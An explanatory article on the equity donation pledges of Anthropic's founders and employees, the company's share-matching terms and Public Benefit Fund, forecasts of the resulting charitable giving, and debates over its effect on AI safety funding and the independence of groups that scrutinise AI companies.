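# Anthropic employees' pledges to donate their equity, 2025–2026

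## Up to the end of 2025: how the donation programme works

Employees and founders of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, have promised to give large amounts of their stock to charity, and the company has made a separate commitment of its own. Employees have pledged part of their equity (shares or rights to receive shares), and Anthropic matches their gifts with shares of its own. The founders' pledge is a personal statement by the seven co-founders that they intend to give away 80% of their Anthropic wealth. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5% of its shares to the Public Benefit Fund in October 2026, subject to a stockholder vote, and set up the fund as a limited liability company that it wholly owns. Employees' gifts do not pass through this fund.

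Press totals often mix these categories. Canelakes (2026) notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that an estimate by the news site TechCrunch adds up the fund, the employees' pledges and the match, but leaves out the founders' pledge.

The interest in giving is older than the company. At a public discussion in April 2025, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and now chief science officer, described a car ride he shared with Dario Amodei, now chief executive, when both were doctoral students. They talked about which charitable causes could do the most good (retold in Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). That question is central to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where a donation does the most good. Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and the Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell have all signed a public promise to give at least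 10% of their income to effective charities, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Having such people among its early staff makes the company's unusually generous matching terms less surprising.

### Shares that were hard to sell

Young technology companies pay their staff partly in equity. An employee typically receives a grant on joining and earns it in instalments, a process called vesting that usually takes four years. If the company does well, the grant can become worth far more than the salary.

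Employees who hold stock in a private company generally have to wait for it to arrange or approve a sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before listing on the stock exchange, confirms that its ordinary shares had no public market until then. One common way to arrange a sale is a tender offer, in which buyers offer to take shares from staff at a set price. Anthropic opened one in February 2026, for up to $6 billion of stock, and according to Transformer, this was the first chance for current and former employees to sell. Through 2025, an employee could therefore own shares worth millions but have little cash to donate, so a large gift had to be made in shares.

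Such gifts usually go into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account at a sponsoring organisation that is itself a registered charity. The donor gives up the assets permanently, and the sponsor becomes their legal owner. Once the sponsor can sell the shares, it does so and holds the proceeds. The donor then recommends grants to working charities, and the sponsor normally follows the recommendation. This is convenient for someone with a demanding job, because they can choose the recipients years after deciding to give, but it also means the money can go undistributed for years. Donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, as Canelakes points out, whereas private foundations in the United States must pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year.

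Tax is the other reason to give shares instead of cash. If an early employee's shares cost next to nothing, almost the whole sale price is taxable gain. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site and not a strong source, puts the saving from donating stock instead of selling it at about 37% in California. That matches the combined rate for top earners, who pay 20% federal tax on long-term gains, a 3.8% federal surtax on investment income, and California's top rate of 13.3%. At those rates, someone who sold $1 million of such shares would have about $630,000 left to donate, but could give the full $1 million by donating the shares directly, because the sponsoring charity pays no tax when it sells them.

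A donor who has held the shares for more than a year also gets an income tax deduction for their market value. This deduction cannot exceed 30% of income in any year, but the donor can carry the unused part forward for five years. The tax saving is smaller for shares on which the employee has already paid income tax, because less of their value is untaxed gain.

### The match, step by step

Employees can pledge a fraction of their equity grant, up to a cap. People close to the company say early staff had this option when they joined. Anthropic then matches the pledged shares at a fixed ratio with shares of its own. Both sets of shares are for charity, typically through a donor-advised fund, and the employee advises on where the money goes once the stock can be sold.

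The cap and the matching ratio depend on when the employee joined. Employees who joined in 2024 or earlier could pledge up to half of their stock, and Anthropic added three shares for each share pledged. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, and Anthropic adds one share for each. The ratios are well sourced, since Canelakes takes them from plan documents that Anthropic filed with its S-1. The figures for the caps come from Anthropic's careers page and from forum users' recollections of an earlier version of it.

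Take two employees with $10 million of stock each, both of whom give the maximum.

| | Joined in 2024 or earlier | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the pledge | half | a quarter |
| Shares Anthropic adds for each one given | 3 | 1 |
| Employee gives | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Anthropic adds | $15 million | $2.5 million |
| Charities receive | $20 million | $5 million |
| Employee keeps, before tax | $5 million | $7.5 million |

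Charities receive four times as much from the early employee because the higher matching ratio doubles the total and the higher cap doubles it again. If the early employee gave only a quarter of the stock, the $2.5 million gift would draw $7.5 million from the company, for a total of $10 million, twice the total from the later hire's gift.

The early terms look even better after accounting for tax. If an employee would have paid 37% tax on selling, donating $5 million of stock means giving up about $3.15 million in cash. Charities receive $20 million, more than six dollars for every dollar the employee gives up. At the same tax rate, they receive a little over three dollars for every dollar the later hire gives up. Even someone with only a mild wish to give might accept such an offer, and Longterm Wiki treats the match as the main reason employees' equity has gone into donor-advised funds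 at all.

All these sums, including the employee's gift and the match, are in shares, so their value rises and falls with the company's.

Anthropic contributes the same number of matching shares whether an employee supports AI safety research, malaria nets, animal welfare or a local food bank. The recipient must have 501(c)(3) status, the US tax category for charitable organisations, which rules out political campaigns. For some staff this is a real drawback. One employee who had pledged half of their equity has since wondered publicly whether that was a mistake, because political donations might do more good than the match and the tax saving together.

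### When the terms changed, and for whom

Outsiders noticed no announcement when Anthropic changed its donation match. In early 2025 Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, checked Anthropic's careers page for a model for his own staff's pay. He then posted as akrolsmir on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. His post, *akrolsmir's shortform*, reported that the page now listed a 1-to-1 match on up to 25% of an equity grant. He remembered a 3-to-1 match, and could point to a forum comment from February 2023 that gave that figure. He asked if anyone knew the reason for the change, but nobody in the thread gave one.

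The obvious explanation is that Anthropic cut the match to save shares, though this is an inference. Under the old terms, an employee who pledged the maximum drew matching shares equal to 150% of the original grant. Under the new terms, the most anyone can draw is 25%, a sixth as much. Other shareholders have reason to care about the difference, since matching shares reduce the percentage of the company they own. Weinberg later reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, for the news site The Information, that prospective investors in the IPO had seen the cost of this giving as a non-cash expense in Anthropic's figures.

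The date of the change is also a little uncertain. According to Longterm Wiki, the new terms began in 2025. In *evhub's shortform*, a LessWrong discussion started by the Anthropic safety researcher evhub, a commenter put the cut-off earlier, at "May/June-ish 2024". The commenter added that people who had joined before then kept the 3-to-1 match, and that an interview with Amodei had already suggested the lower ratio for new staff. The discrepancy matters only for people hired in the second half of 2024. In both accounts, Anthropic changed the offer for new staff and kept its earlier promises.

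Whether the co-founders can use the match matters more, because their stakes are so large. One participant in Chen's thread calculated that, if they can, a founder who pledged half of a holding at 3-to-1 would oblige Anthropic to contribute shares worth one and a half times the entire holding. Another participant doubted that the terms applied to founders, and a commenter elsewhere on the EA Forum wrote, partly from memory, that the 3-to-1 match applied to early employees but not to co-founders. Canelakes also describes the match as applying to employees' shares and lists the founders' pledge separately, which is consistent with founders being excluded but doesn't prove it.

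### What outsiders believed in 2025

Chen also tried to estimate how much money was coming. Anthropic was then reportedly raising funds at a valuation of $60 billion. He assumed that founders and employees together owned 30% of the company, that half of this had vested, that 20% of employees would donate, and that those donors would give 20% of their equity over the next four years:

$60 billion × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 4 = $90 million a year

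With a 1-to-1 match the total would be $180 million a year, and with a 3-to-1 match $360 million. Chen called the estimate conservative. One person replied that it was very optimistic to expect a fifth of employees to give away a fifth of their equity so soon. The response was an offer to bet, at even odds, that donations from Anthropic equity would pass $400 million within four years, excluding matches. The estimate, also without matches, comes to $360 million over the same period, so the bet was only slightly bolder.

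The sceptic thought that donations would depend largely on the founders, and cited an estimate by *Forbes* that each still held more than 2% of the company, worth at least $1.2 billion. The sceptic argued that people that rich lose little by giving a large part away, but also saw a significant chance that the equity would become worthless. Another commenter replied that donations would far exceed $400 million unless Anthropic lost more than 85% of its value. Commenters also disagreed about how much weight to put on Anthropic's reputation as a company founded by effective altruists. One thought the description had once been true but no longer was, since the founders never brought up the movement in interviews and denied the connection when journalists asked.

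Two of Chen's inputs turned out to be much too low. He assumed that a fifth of Anthropic's staff took part in the programme, but about half do, according to Canelakes. He also assumed a valuation of $60 billion, and the actual figure was several times that before the end of 2025. In early December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, who directs a disease-detection project at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, was working from a possible valuation of $300 billion. With that valuation and Chen's other assumptions unchanged, Chen's formula gives $450 million a year before any match.

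Kaufman thought the new money could run into the billions and concluded, as Transformer also reports, that donors who expected much more funding later should give more now. If a charity will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year, an extra $100,000 would increase its budget by about a tenth this year but only about a hundredth next year. Giving earlier also gives the charity time to hire, so it can use the later money better.

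Some guesses were still low. One forum user expected donations to total $250 million to $1 billion, mostly in the first few years, arguing that very few people give away half of what they have.

Much of this debate relied on hearsay. Anthropic's careers page gave the terms for new hires, but outsiders did not know how many employees had pledged or how much. They learned from forum comments that early staff had kept the 3-to-1 match. Some people assumed that pledged shares were already in donor-advised funds but could not confirm it.

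The founders' pledge was the largest of these uncertain items. A former employee wrote in the LessWrong discussion that it was reasonable to believe the founders had pledged much of their equity, and others repeated the 80% figure, which they said they had heard from someone at the company. The pledge had apparently come up in public once, briefly, in a long video in December 2024, but few people seem to have noticed it before Amodei put it in writing in January 2026.

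## 2026: the pledges become public, and charities and funders prepare

In January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI, that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He added that staff had individually pledged shares "worth billions at current prices" and that the company had committed to matching those gifts. He did not name recipients or set dates.

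Amodei made the announcement as part of an argument about inequality. He expects AI to make a few people enormously rich while many others lose their value as workers. He writes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP, equivalent to about $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk already has about $700 billion. Amodei can imagine AI companies worth $30 trillion and personal fortunes in the trillions. He fears for democracy as well as living standards. Governments have to listen to ordinary people partly because the economy needs them, and if it stops needing them, a small rich group could in effect control policy.

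In his view, this obliges wealthy people to help, and he criticises those in the technology industry who dismiss philanthropy as fraudulent or useless. He points to the Gates Foundation and to PEPFAR, the US government's programme against HIV, as examples of giving and public spending that have saved tens of millions of lives. He thinks a problem this large will also need government action, chiefly progressive taxation, and he regards all these measures as ways to buy time.

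Amodei also wants those leading the AI boom to give away "both their wealth and their power". The pledges give away wealth more clearly than power, because donors still choose who gets the money. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, has long objected to this feature of philanthropy. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* records his July 2026 debate with Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Reich argued that big donors turn private assets into public influence, so they deserve scrutiny more than gratitude. He thinks the best thing they can do is fund long experiments that a legislature can later choose to adopt.

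Berger replied that people who make large gifts, like those who make small ones, are acting on their own idea of the good. He gave the example of a malaria vaccine, whose beneficiaries have no vote in US elections and too little money to interest drug companies. Reich conceded that his theory does not easily apply to giving abroad. His objection is therefore strongest where the donors' money would shape American policy, including AI policy.

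### Which causes may receive the money

No public list of recipients exists, and the people who own the shares have said little about where the money will go. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) presented the founders' pledge as money to address inequality, but Amodei gave inequality as a reason to donate and did not say the money would go to that cause.

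The most specific news about a founder comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Pollard, he said on 20 November that at least one co-founder would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote on LessWrong that his colleagues could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review AI companies' safety claims. The writer Jasmine Sun talked to dozens of employees and found that conversations about the IPO were most often about where to direct the stock in their charitable accounts. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) cites Sun's article, along with reports that some employees expect to support organisations linked to effective altruism. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who directs the research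 funder Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard about contact with a couple of Anthropic employees. None of these people gave an amount.

Political donations are firmer evidence of what some staff care about, because these donors gave without a match. Transformer counted $401,250 from Anthropic employees to campaigns supporting four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, both prominent advocates of AI safety laws.

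Most predictions about which causes will receive the money are based on personal ties to effective altruism. Ben Mann, a co-founder, explained in a 2019 blog post why he identified as an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Dario's sister, is married to Karnofsky. In February 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. They were a small part of a workforce that had reached 5,300 by November. Both Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement. Dario said in 2023 that he was sympathetic to much of it but not a member, and Daniela said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term.

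Transformer infers from these ties that much of the money will go to AI safety groups whose work suits a company like Anthropic, such as those that test models, study alignment or draft practical rules. It expects little money to go to groups that want AI development to stop, such as PauseAI. Donors who rely on GiveWell would mostly fund malaria drugs, bed nets, vitamin supplements and vaccines. Animal charities also hope for donations. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, Woo describes how groups working on causes that mainstream philanthropy overlooks are talking to potential donors.

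Berger, who is well placed to judge, expects the new donors to follow established advisers less than many outsiders think they will. Counting OpenAI's foundation among them, he thought "well under 50 percent" would defer to organisations like his own.

### Forecasts of yearly giving

The best-known forecast comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy*, published on 19 May 2026 by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. She estimated that AI wealth would add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving, based on three pools of money that she assumed would each pay out 10% a year.

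| Pool | How Ransohoff estimated it | Total | At 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850 billion | $220 billion | $22 billion |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of a 13% stake in $900 billion | $90 billion | $9 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | earlier estimate, adjusted for a higher valuation | $60 billion | $6 billion |
| All three | | $370 billion | $37 billion |

Well over half of the money would come from OpenAI's foundation, and about $6 billion a year from Anthropic's employees. Ransohoff based the employee figure on an estimate of $20–40 billion in their donor-advised funds when Anthropic was worth $350 billion. Scaling that estimate to a $900 billion valuation gives $51–103 billion, so her $60 billion is near the bottom of the range.

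She chose 10% because foundations pay out 5–9% of their assets a year on average and donor-advised funds 20–25%. If both companies doubled in value and donors paid out 15%, the same calculation would give $111 billion, roughly her upper figure of $100 billion. She describes these figures as intended spending and warns that actual spending could be much lower if donors find too little they want to fund.

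Her figure is easy to confuse with the $37.8 billion that Transformer published in March. Transformer estimated the seven founders' entire pledge, to be paid once, and assumed that each founder held about 1.8% of a company worth $380 billion.

Berger thought Ransohoff's numbers were reasonable as orders of magnitude. He put the assets at perhaps $400 billion and the yearly giving at $40 billion, with a very wide range around both. That yearly giving would be about as much as the United States cut from foreign aid in 2025, or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but less than a tenth of all American charitable giving. TNW, a technology news site, points out that Berger was restating Ransohoff's model and that his organisation is the largest expected beneficiary, so his agreement is not fully independent support.

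Reich thought the estimate could be far too high or far too low. Wealthy Americans have tended to give away only 1–1.5% a year, he said, and wealth advisers are already encouraging Anthropic staff to leave money in donor-advised funds until they have a strategy. Berger answered that such funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted an average of 15–20%, but noted that the industry doesn't publish figures for individual accounts, some of which may pay out nothing for decades.

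Reich's low rate is a share of everything rich people own, while Ransohoff's 10% is a share of money already meant for charity. The low rate is most relevant to the founders, who still own their shares. If they gave 1.5% of their total holdings each year, Ransohoff's estimate would fall from $37 billion to about $30 billion.

Donors could also move faster than she assumed. Reich noted that anyone who expects AI to bring material abundance within 10 or 20 years has good reason to give now, because there may be fewer needs to meet later. Adam Nash expects AI workers to give quickly, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. He runs Daffy, which provides donor-advised funds and works with Anthropic.

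### Whether AI safety could use the money

Even a modest share of these sums would substantially increase spending on AI safety. A writer on LessWrong estimated in 2026 that the field's nonprofits spend about $1 billion a year. Employees' gifts and the company's match were worth about $76 billion at the IPO price. If a tenth of that went to AI safety over ten years, the extra $760 million a year would raise the field's spending by about three quarters.

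The $1 billion figure may be too high, which would make the proportional increase larger. Coefficient Giving says it provides a large share of the philanthropic money for AI safety, but it gave only a little over $1 billion to all its causes combined in 2025. If the field spends $500 million a year, the extra $760 million would more than double its budget.

Some forecasts are much higher. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a scenario model, projects $6.84 billion a year for the field. Its core result counts only the OpenAI Foundation and the wealth of Anthropic's founders, and in its main scenario much of the money from both becomes available in 2028. The model also estimates employee money at $10.9 billion, less than a fifth of Ransohoff's $60 billion. Using her figure instead raises the model's total assets from $310.7 billion to $359.8 billion, close to her total of $370 billion. Forecasts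 with similar totals can still differ widely on how much reaches AI safety, because that also depends on when donors can sell, how fast they give and which causes they choose.

The LessWrong writer doubted that existing organisations could use such amounts well, arguing that funders have already taken the best opportunities. An extra dollar therefore does several times less good than the average one, and doubling the field's spending would cut the value of an extra dollar by about another half. The most capable people and groups already have funding, and the first hundred researchers in a field take up its most important problems, so the next hundred do less good even if they are just as able. By this reasoning, $760 million a year would still be useful but would achieve much less than the first billion did.

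Donors could pay for AI systems to do safety research, which would ease the shortage of people. The writer thought this might eventually absorb almost any amount of money, but was unsure whether donors could spend even $10 billion on it effectively.

Ransohoff sees the same shortage across philanthropy. She calculated that $50 billion a year would cover the budgets of 100 organizations the size of GiveWell, or 5,000 the size of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that spends about $10 million a year. A reader objected that the United States already has more than 1.5 million charities, most of them small, and that $50 billion would pay for 200,000 grants of $250,000. That objection is a good one for food banks and clinics but much weaker for AI safety, where few existing charities have staff who can test an advanced model.

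### The argument for giving sooner

If far more money is coming, donors who can give today have a reason not to wait. Kaufman (2025) applied this reasoning to his own budget in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* He normally gives away half his income, and in December 2025 he was considering using savings to give more. He also regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

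Kaufman said he could be wrong because Anthropic could fail, employees might have to wait years to sell, or they might want to fund different things. At the time, a prediction market's median date for an IPO was June 2027. Anthropic went public seven months earlier than that, but most employees' shares stay locked up until the spring of 2027.

One commenter questioned the size of the effect. Kaufman had used the example of a charity whose income rose tenfold in a year. Funding linked to effective altruism was about $900 million a year, so a tenfold rise across the movement would require $9 billion, or 3% of the $300 billion valuation Kaufman was using. The commenter also argued that the largest funders should already have been shifting money towards the years when it would do most good, so a sudden drop in the value of a donation would mean that they had badly misjudged what was coming.

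Coefficient Giving's later decisions suggest that it had not yet made much of this adjustment. Around the time of Kaufman's post, it committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. On 23 July it raised this to $1 billion, according to ICTworks, a site about technology in international development. Coefficient Giving explained that it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Berger also argued in the July debate that donors with cash should spend faster, because the most cost-effective funding gaps may close once the new money arrives.

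Other replies to Kaufman were about the choice of cause. On global health, the argument was that cuts to American and European aid had left gaps that could matter more than anything Anthropic's staff might do. On pausing AI, it was that campaigns probably could not expect much from those employees, so the coming wealth gave the campaigns' supporters no special reason to hurry. For animal welfare, one commenter suggested funding risky new organisations now so they would be ready for larger donors a year later.

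### How charities and funders prepared

The increase to $1 billion was the largest visible preparation. It nearly matched what Coefficient Giving had spent on all causes in 2025, its biggest year. The money pays for preventive malaria medicine, bed nets, vitamin A and incentives for vaccination, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa.

Coefficient Giving had also made it easier for new donors to give through it. When it took its present name in November 2025, it set up separate funds for causes such as global health, AI safety and animal welfare, open to people giving more than $250,000 a year. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar help to large donors interested in AI safety. Such funds do most of the work of choosing recipients for donors.

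GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth. One was phones, which recipients need to receive the transfers. The charity supplies them for about $15, usually deducted from the first payment, and in 2026 it secured investment to build a supply chain for many more. Nick Allardice, its chief executive, told Pollard of "cautious optimism" about the expected money. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) suggests ways to spend on global health, including a much larger vaccination effort and care for mothers and newborns.

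The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 gave charities a reason to be careful. FTX had been a major source of money for effective altruist groups, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud. Some groups had relied on grants that never came, and others had to return money. Kaufman told Transformer that charities would not risk having to return Anthropic employees' gifts even if the AI industry collapsed, because the staff earned their shares legitimately. Charities could still come to rely on gifts that never arrive, but Shorb said that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder.

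Some charities approached the employees directly. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a WhatsApp group in which someone asked for recommendations to pass on to Anthropic staff. Everyone in the group, including the post's author, began recommending their own charity, fund or pet project. The author advises charities to stop sending cold emails and to earn the approval of evaluators the staff already trust. This is sensible for a single charity, but if everyone does it, a few evaluators will have even more influence over where the money goes.

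### Can AI safety groups stay independent?

Some of the likely recipients exist partly to check on companies like Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing risks from its models. The policy recommends that leading developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. This requirement would rule out a reviewer that held donated Anthropic shares. It might not rule out one that relied on grants from Anthropic's employees, even though that reviewer could lose income by publishing a damaging report.

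Donors can influence a field through their choice of which groups to fund, without threatening anyone. A commenter on the EA Forum predicted that donors from the AI industry would favour charities that suit their interests, and that critics could portray groups taking the money as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders. Transformer adds that many of the organisations monitoring AI companies already share a worldview with Anthropic's staff, and that billions of dollars would strengthen that view at the expense of others.

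The budgets of groups that scrutinize AI companies would also come to depend on those companies' share prices. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", since the next large source of money is equity in the companies being examined. A scandal at Anthropic could then shrink its critics' budgets when the public most needed their work.

Coefficient Giving already faces a version of this problem. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who invested early in Anthropic. In 2025, he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Her allegation is the most concrete in this dispute, but a funder could turn down a group for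 many reasons, and the allegation concerns an established funder rather than Anthropic's employees.

One argument for accepting the money is that the field now depends on a single funder, Coefficient Giving, which published an appeal in October 2025 for more funders to correct its blind spots. Hundreds of employees deciding separately could support a wider range of work, provided they do not all follow the same advisers. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a harsh critic of effective altruism, would welcome gifts from Anthropic's staff to improve their own industry, because they understand it better than they understand distant poverty. He also warns that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky, and that resisting competitive pressure will require accountability mechanisms for the whole industry.

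Recipients can protect themselves with rules, but their practices vary. METR, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Its written rule allows gifts from many ordinary employees, but METR says it has been much stricter in practice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from those companies' staff. Clear rules would address much of the concern about individual reviewers, but donors could still favour groups that already agree with them.

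Shultz objects to the donors' philosophy. He argues that effective altruism encourages rich technologists to believe they know better than everyone else where their money should go, and he sees Bankman-Fried as an example of the result. He also cites a 2010 blog post in which Amodei compared a $10,000 gift to a tuberculosis charity with one to vaccinate African children. Amodei wrote that an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's, though he reportedly changed his mind later. Shultz finds putting numbers on lives alienating. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated the passage in October 2026 as an example of Anthropic's "insane beliefs".

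Anyone deciding which of two such charities should get $10,000 has to make some comparison of this kind, even if they never write it down. Shultz is more persuasive about who decides. A few thousand people at one company may soon direct more money than most governments spend on foreign aid, and nobody elected them. But the same would be true if they gave it all to universities and hospitals.

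## October and November 2026: what the IPO filing revealed about the size of the pledges

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders estimated the pledges by guessing how much of Anthropic its founders and staff owned. The S-1, which became public on 26 October, replaced some of those guesses with share counts for the co-founders and the Public Benefit Fund. The IPO three weeks later put a price on the shares. The only figure for the value of employees' own pledges is still a press estimate.

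Anthropic also said in October that about half of its employees take part in the matching programme, which would be around 2,650 people at the current headcount of 5,300. It said that commitments to the public good cover roughly 20% of its shares, though this figure depends heavily on what counts as a commitment.

### What the match costs other shareholders

The Information published the first accounting figures for the match in October. Weinberg reported that Anthropic had shown prospective investors a non-cash expense of more than $660 million for October 2025 through March 2026. The company's charitable contributions for 2025 came to $540 million. Both figures are second-hand, and both cover the last three months of 2025, so adding them would count some gifts twice.

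The expense is "non-cash" because Anthropic pays the match in shares, but the value of those shares still counts as a cost and lowers its reported profit. The other shareholders bear the cost through dilution, because the company creates new shares and each existing share then represents a smaller part of it.

Suppose a company worth $1,000 has 100 shares, each worth $10, and gives five new shares to charity. It receives nothing in return, so it is still worth $1,000, but each of its 105 shares is now worth about $9.52. The charity has gained about $48, and the original shareholders have lost the same amount between them. An investor with ten shares has lost almost $5.

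Only the company's contributions dilute shareholders, because employees' own gifts and the founders' pledge move existing shares from one owner to another.

The match does not immediately dilute voting power. Pollard reports that Anthropic makes the match in Class N stock. According to the S-1, Class N shares have the same rights as the Class A shares sold to the public, except that they carry no votes and generally become voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A charity that receives matching shares therefore gets their full economic value but almost no say in how Anthropic is run.

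### The Public Benefit Fund

The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares. Anthropic describes this in the S-1 as 5% of its fully diluted shares on 30 June, assuming that Amazon converts all the notes it holds into stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, used the figure to work out a total that the filing does not state:

846.8 million ÷ 0.05 = about 16.9 billion shares

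With this total, anyone can express the other promises as percentages of the company.

Anthropic chose a limited liability company over a registered charity so that the fund could switch between different kinds of giving. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and Anthropic cites AI's harm to workers as an example of a problem it could address. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political donations.

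The board may, but does not have to, add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% increase in Anthropic's value above a baseline. According to Canelakes, TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the IPO price of $83. The first addition would therefore become possible at about $124.50 a share, 42% above the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November. At $124.50 a share, the extra 2% would be worth more than $40 billion.

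### How TechCrunch reached $156 billion

On 19 November, the first day of trading, TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's charitable commitments were worth about $156 billion. It used a price of roughly $95 a share and added three amounts:

- $80 billion in the Public Benefit Fund
- $23 billion in shares pledged by employees
- $53 billion in matching shares from Anthropic

Anyone can check the first amount, since 846.8 million shares at $95 are worth $80.4 billion. The other two are estimates that total $76 billion at $95 a share, or about $66 billion at the IPO price. That total leaves out the founders' pledge.

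The $53 billion match on $23 billion of pledges is an average of about 2.3 matching shares for each share pledged. As Anthropic matches early staff at 3-to-1 and later hires at 1-to-1, the average shows how the pledges would have to divide between the two groups. If *x* is the fraction that gets the higher rate, then:

3*x* + 1(1 − *x*) = 2.3, so *x* = 0.65

About 65% of the pledged value would therefore come from people on the early terms. Their $15 billion would draw $45 billion from the company at 3-to-1, and the remaining $8 billion would draw another $8 billion at 1-to-1.

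This split is plausible because early staff received their equity when Anthropic was worth far less, and they could pledge up to half of it. But the 65% is not independent evidence about who has pledged, since TechCrunch may have started by assuming the split. The split also affects the estimated total, which would fall to $126 billion if every pledge were matched 1-to-1 and rise to $172 billion if every pledge were matched 3-to-1.

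The $23 billion averages nearly $9 million for each of the 2,650 participants. The average could be lower if the estimate includes former employees, and a few very early hires probably account for much of the total. The sum is nearly 60 times the $400 million in donations that forum users were betting on in 2025, but that bet was about money given within four years, not pledges.

The accounting figures give a partial check on the size of the match. At the $380 billion valuation of early 2026, an expense of $660 million equaled about 0.17% of the company. TechCrunch's $53 billion estimate corresponds to about 558 million shares, or 3.3% of the company, which is about 19 times as much. Part of the gap must be matching shares that Anthropic contributed before October 2025, when it recorded each one at a much lower value. The $540 million for 2025 could represent 0.2% to 0.9% of the company,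 depending on when in the year Anthropic made the contributions and how much of the sum was stock. TechCrunch's estimate may be too high, but if it is about right, most of the match had probably not yet appeared as an expense by March 2026.

Canelakes compares the estimate with the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. At the 23 November price, Anthropic's $144 billion is nearly a quarter of that. The comparison gives a sense of scale but exaggerates the pledges' relative size, since Americans give a similar sum every year and Anthropic's shares can be given away only once.

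### The founders' $112 billion

The founders' pledge is easier to value, because the S-1 lists what each of the seven owns. Their holdings are almost equal, from about 232 million shares for Sam McCandlish to 244 million for Tom Brown. Together they have 1.69 billion shares, roughly 10% of the company before the IPO. At the IPO price, the pledge is worth:

1.69 billion × 80% × $83 = about $112 billion

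Ben Mann is not one of the seven, although people often call him a co-founder. He does not belong to the company through which the founders vote, and the filing does not disclose his stake.

The $112 billion figure is approximate. It includes stock options, which the founders must pay to exercise, but these make up less than 1% of each holding. The filing also named all seven founders as sellers in the IPO, so some of their equity may now be cash. Amodei's January essay described the pledge as 80% of the founders' wealth, while the S-1 describes it as 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic. The difference is small today because their wealth is almost entirely Anthropic stock, but it could matter if they sell shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere.

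At least one founder has already given some shares away. According to Lichtenberg, 4.6 million of the 245 million shares listed under Dario Amodei's name, a little under 2%, are in donor-advised funds. Amodei no longer owns these shares but still votes them by agreement. They were worth about $400 million on 23 November.

The founders would lose little control by giving away the rest. Through a special share, they jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder can give away up to 98% of the Class A shares they held at the IPO and still help decide how to cast those votes. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint most of the board, which limits the founders' power whether or not they donate.

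### How the estimates grew

Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in early 2026 to $965 billion (Nolan, 2026) by June and about $1.5 trillion at the IPO. Estimates of the founders' pledge also rose, but less steadily.

| 2026 | Anthropic's valuation | Founders' share of the company | Value of their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, Transformer | $380 billion | about 12.5% | $38 billion |
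| May, Ransohoff | $900 billion | 13% | $90 billion |
| October, Sataua | $965 billion | 10% | $79 billion |
| 18 November, IPO price | $1.5 trillion | about 9% | $112 billion |
| 23 November, closing price | $1.6 trillion | about 9% | $118 billion |

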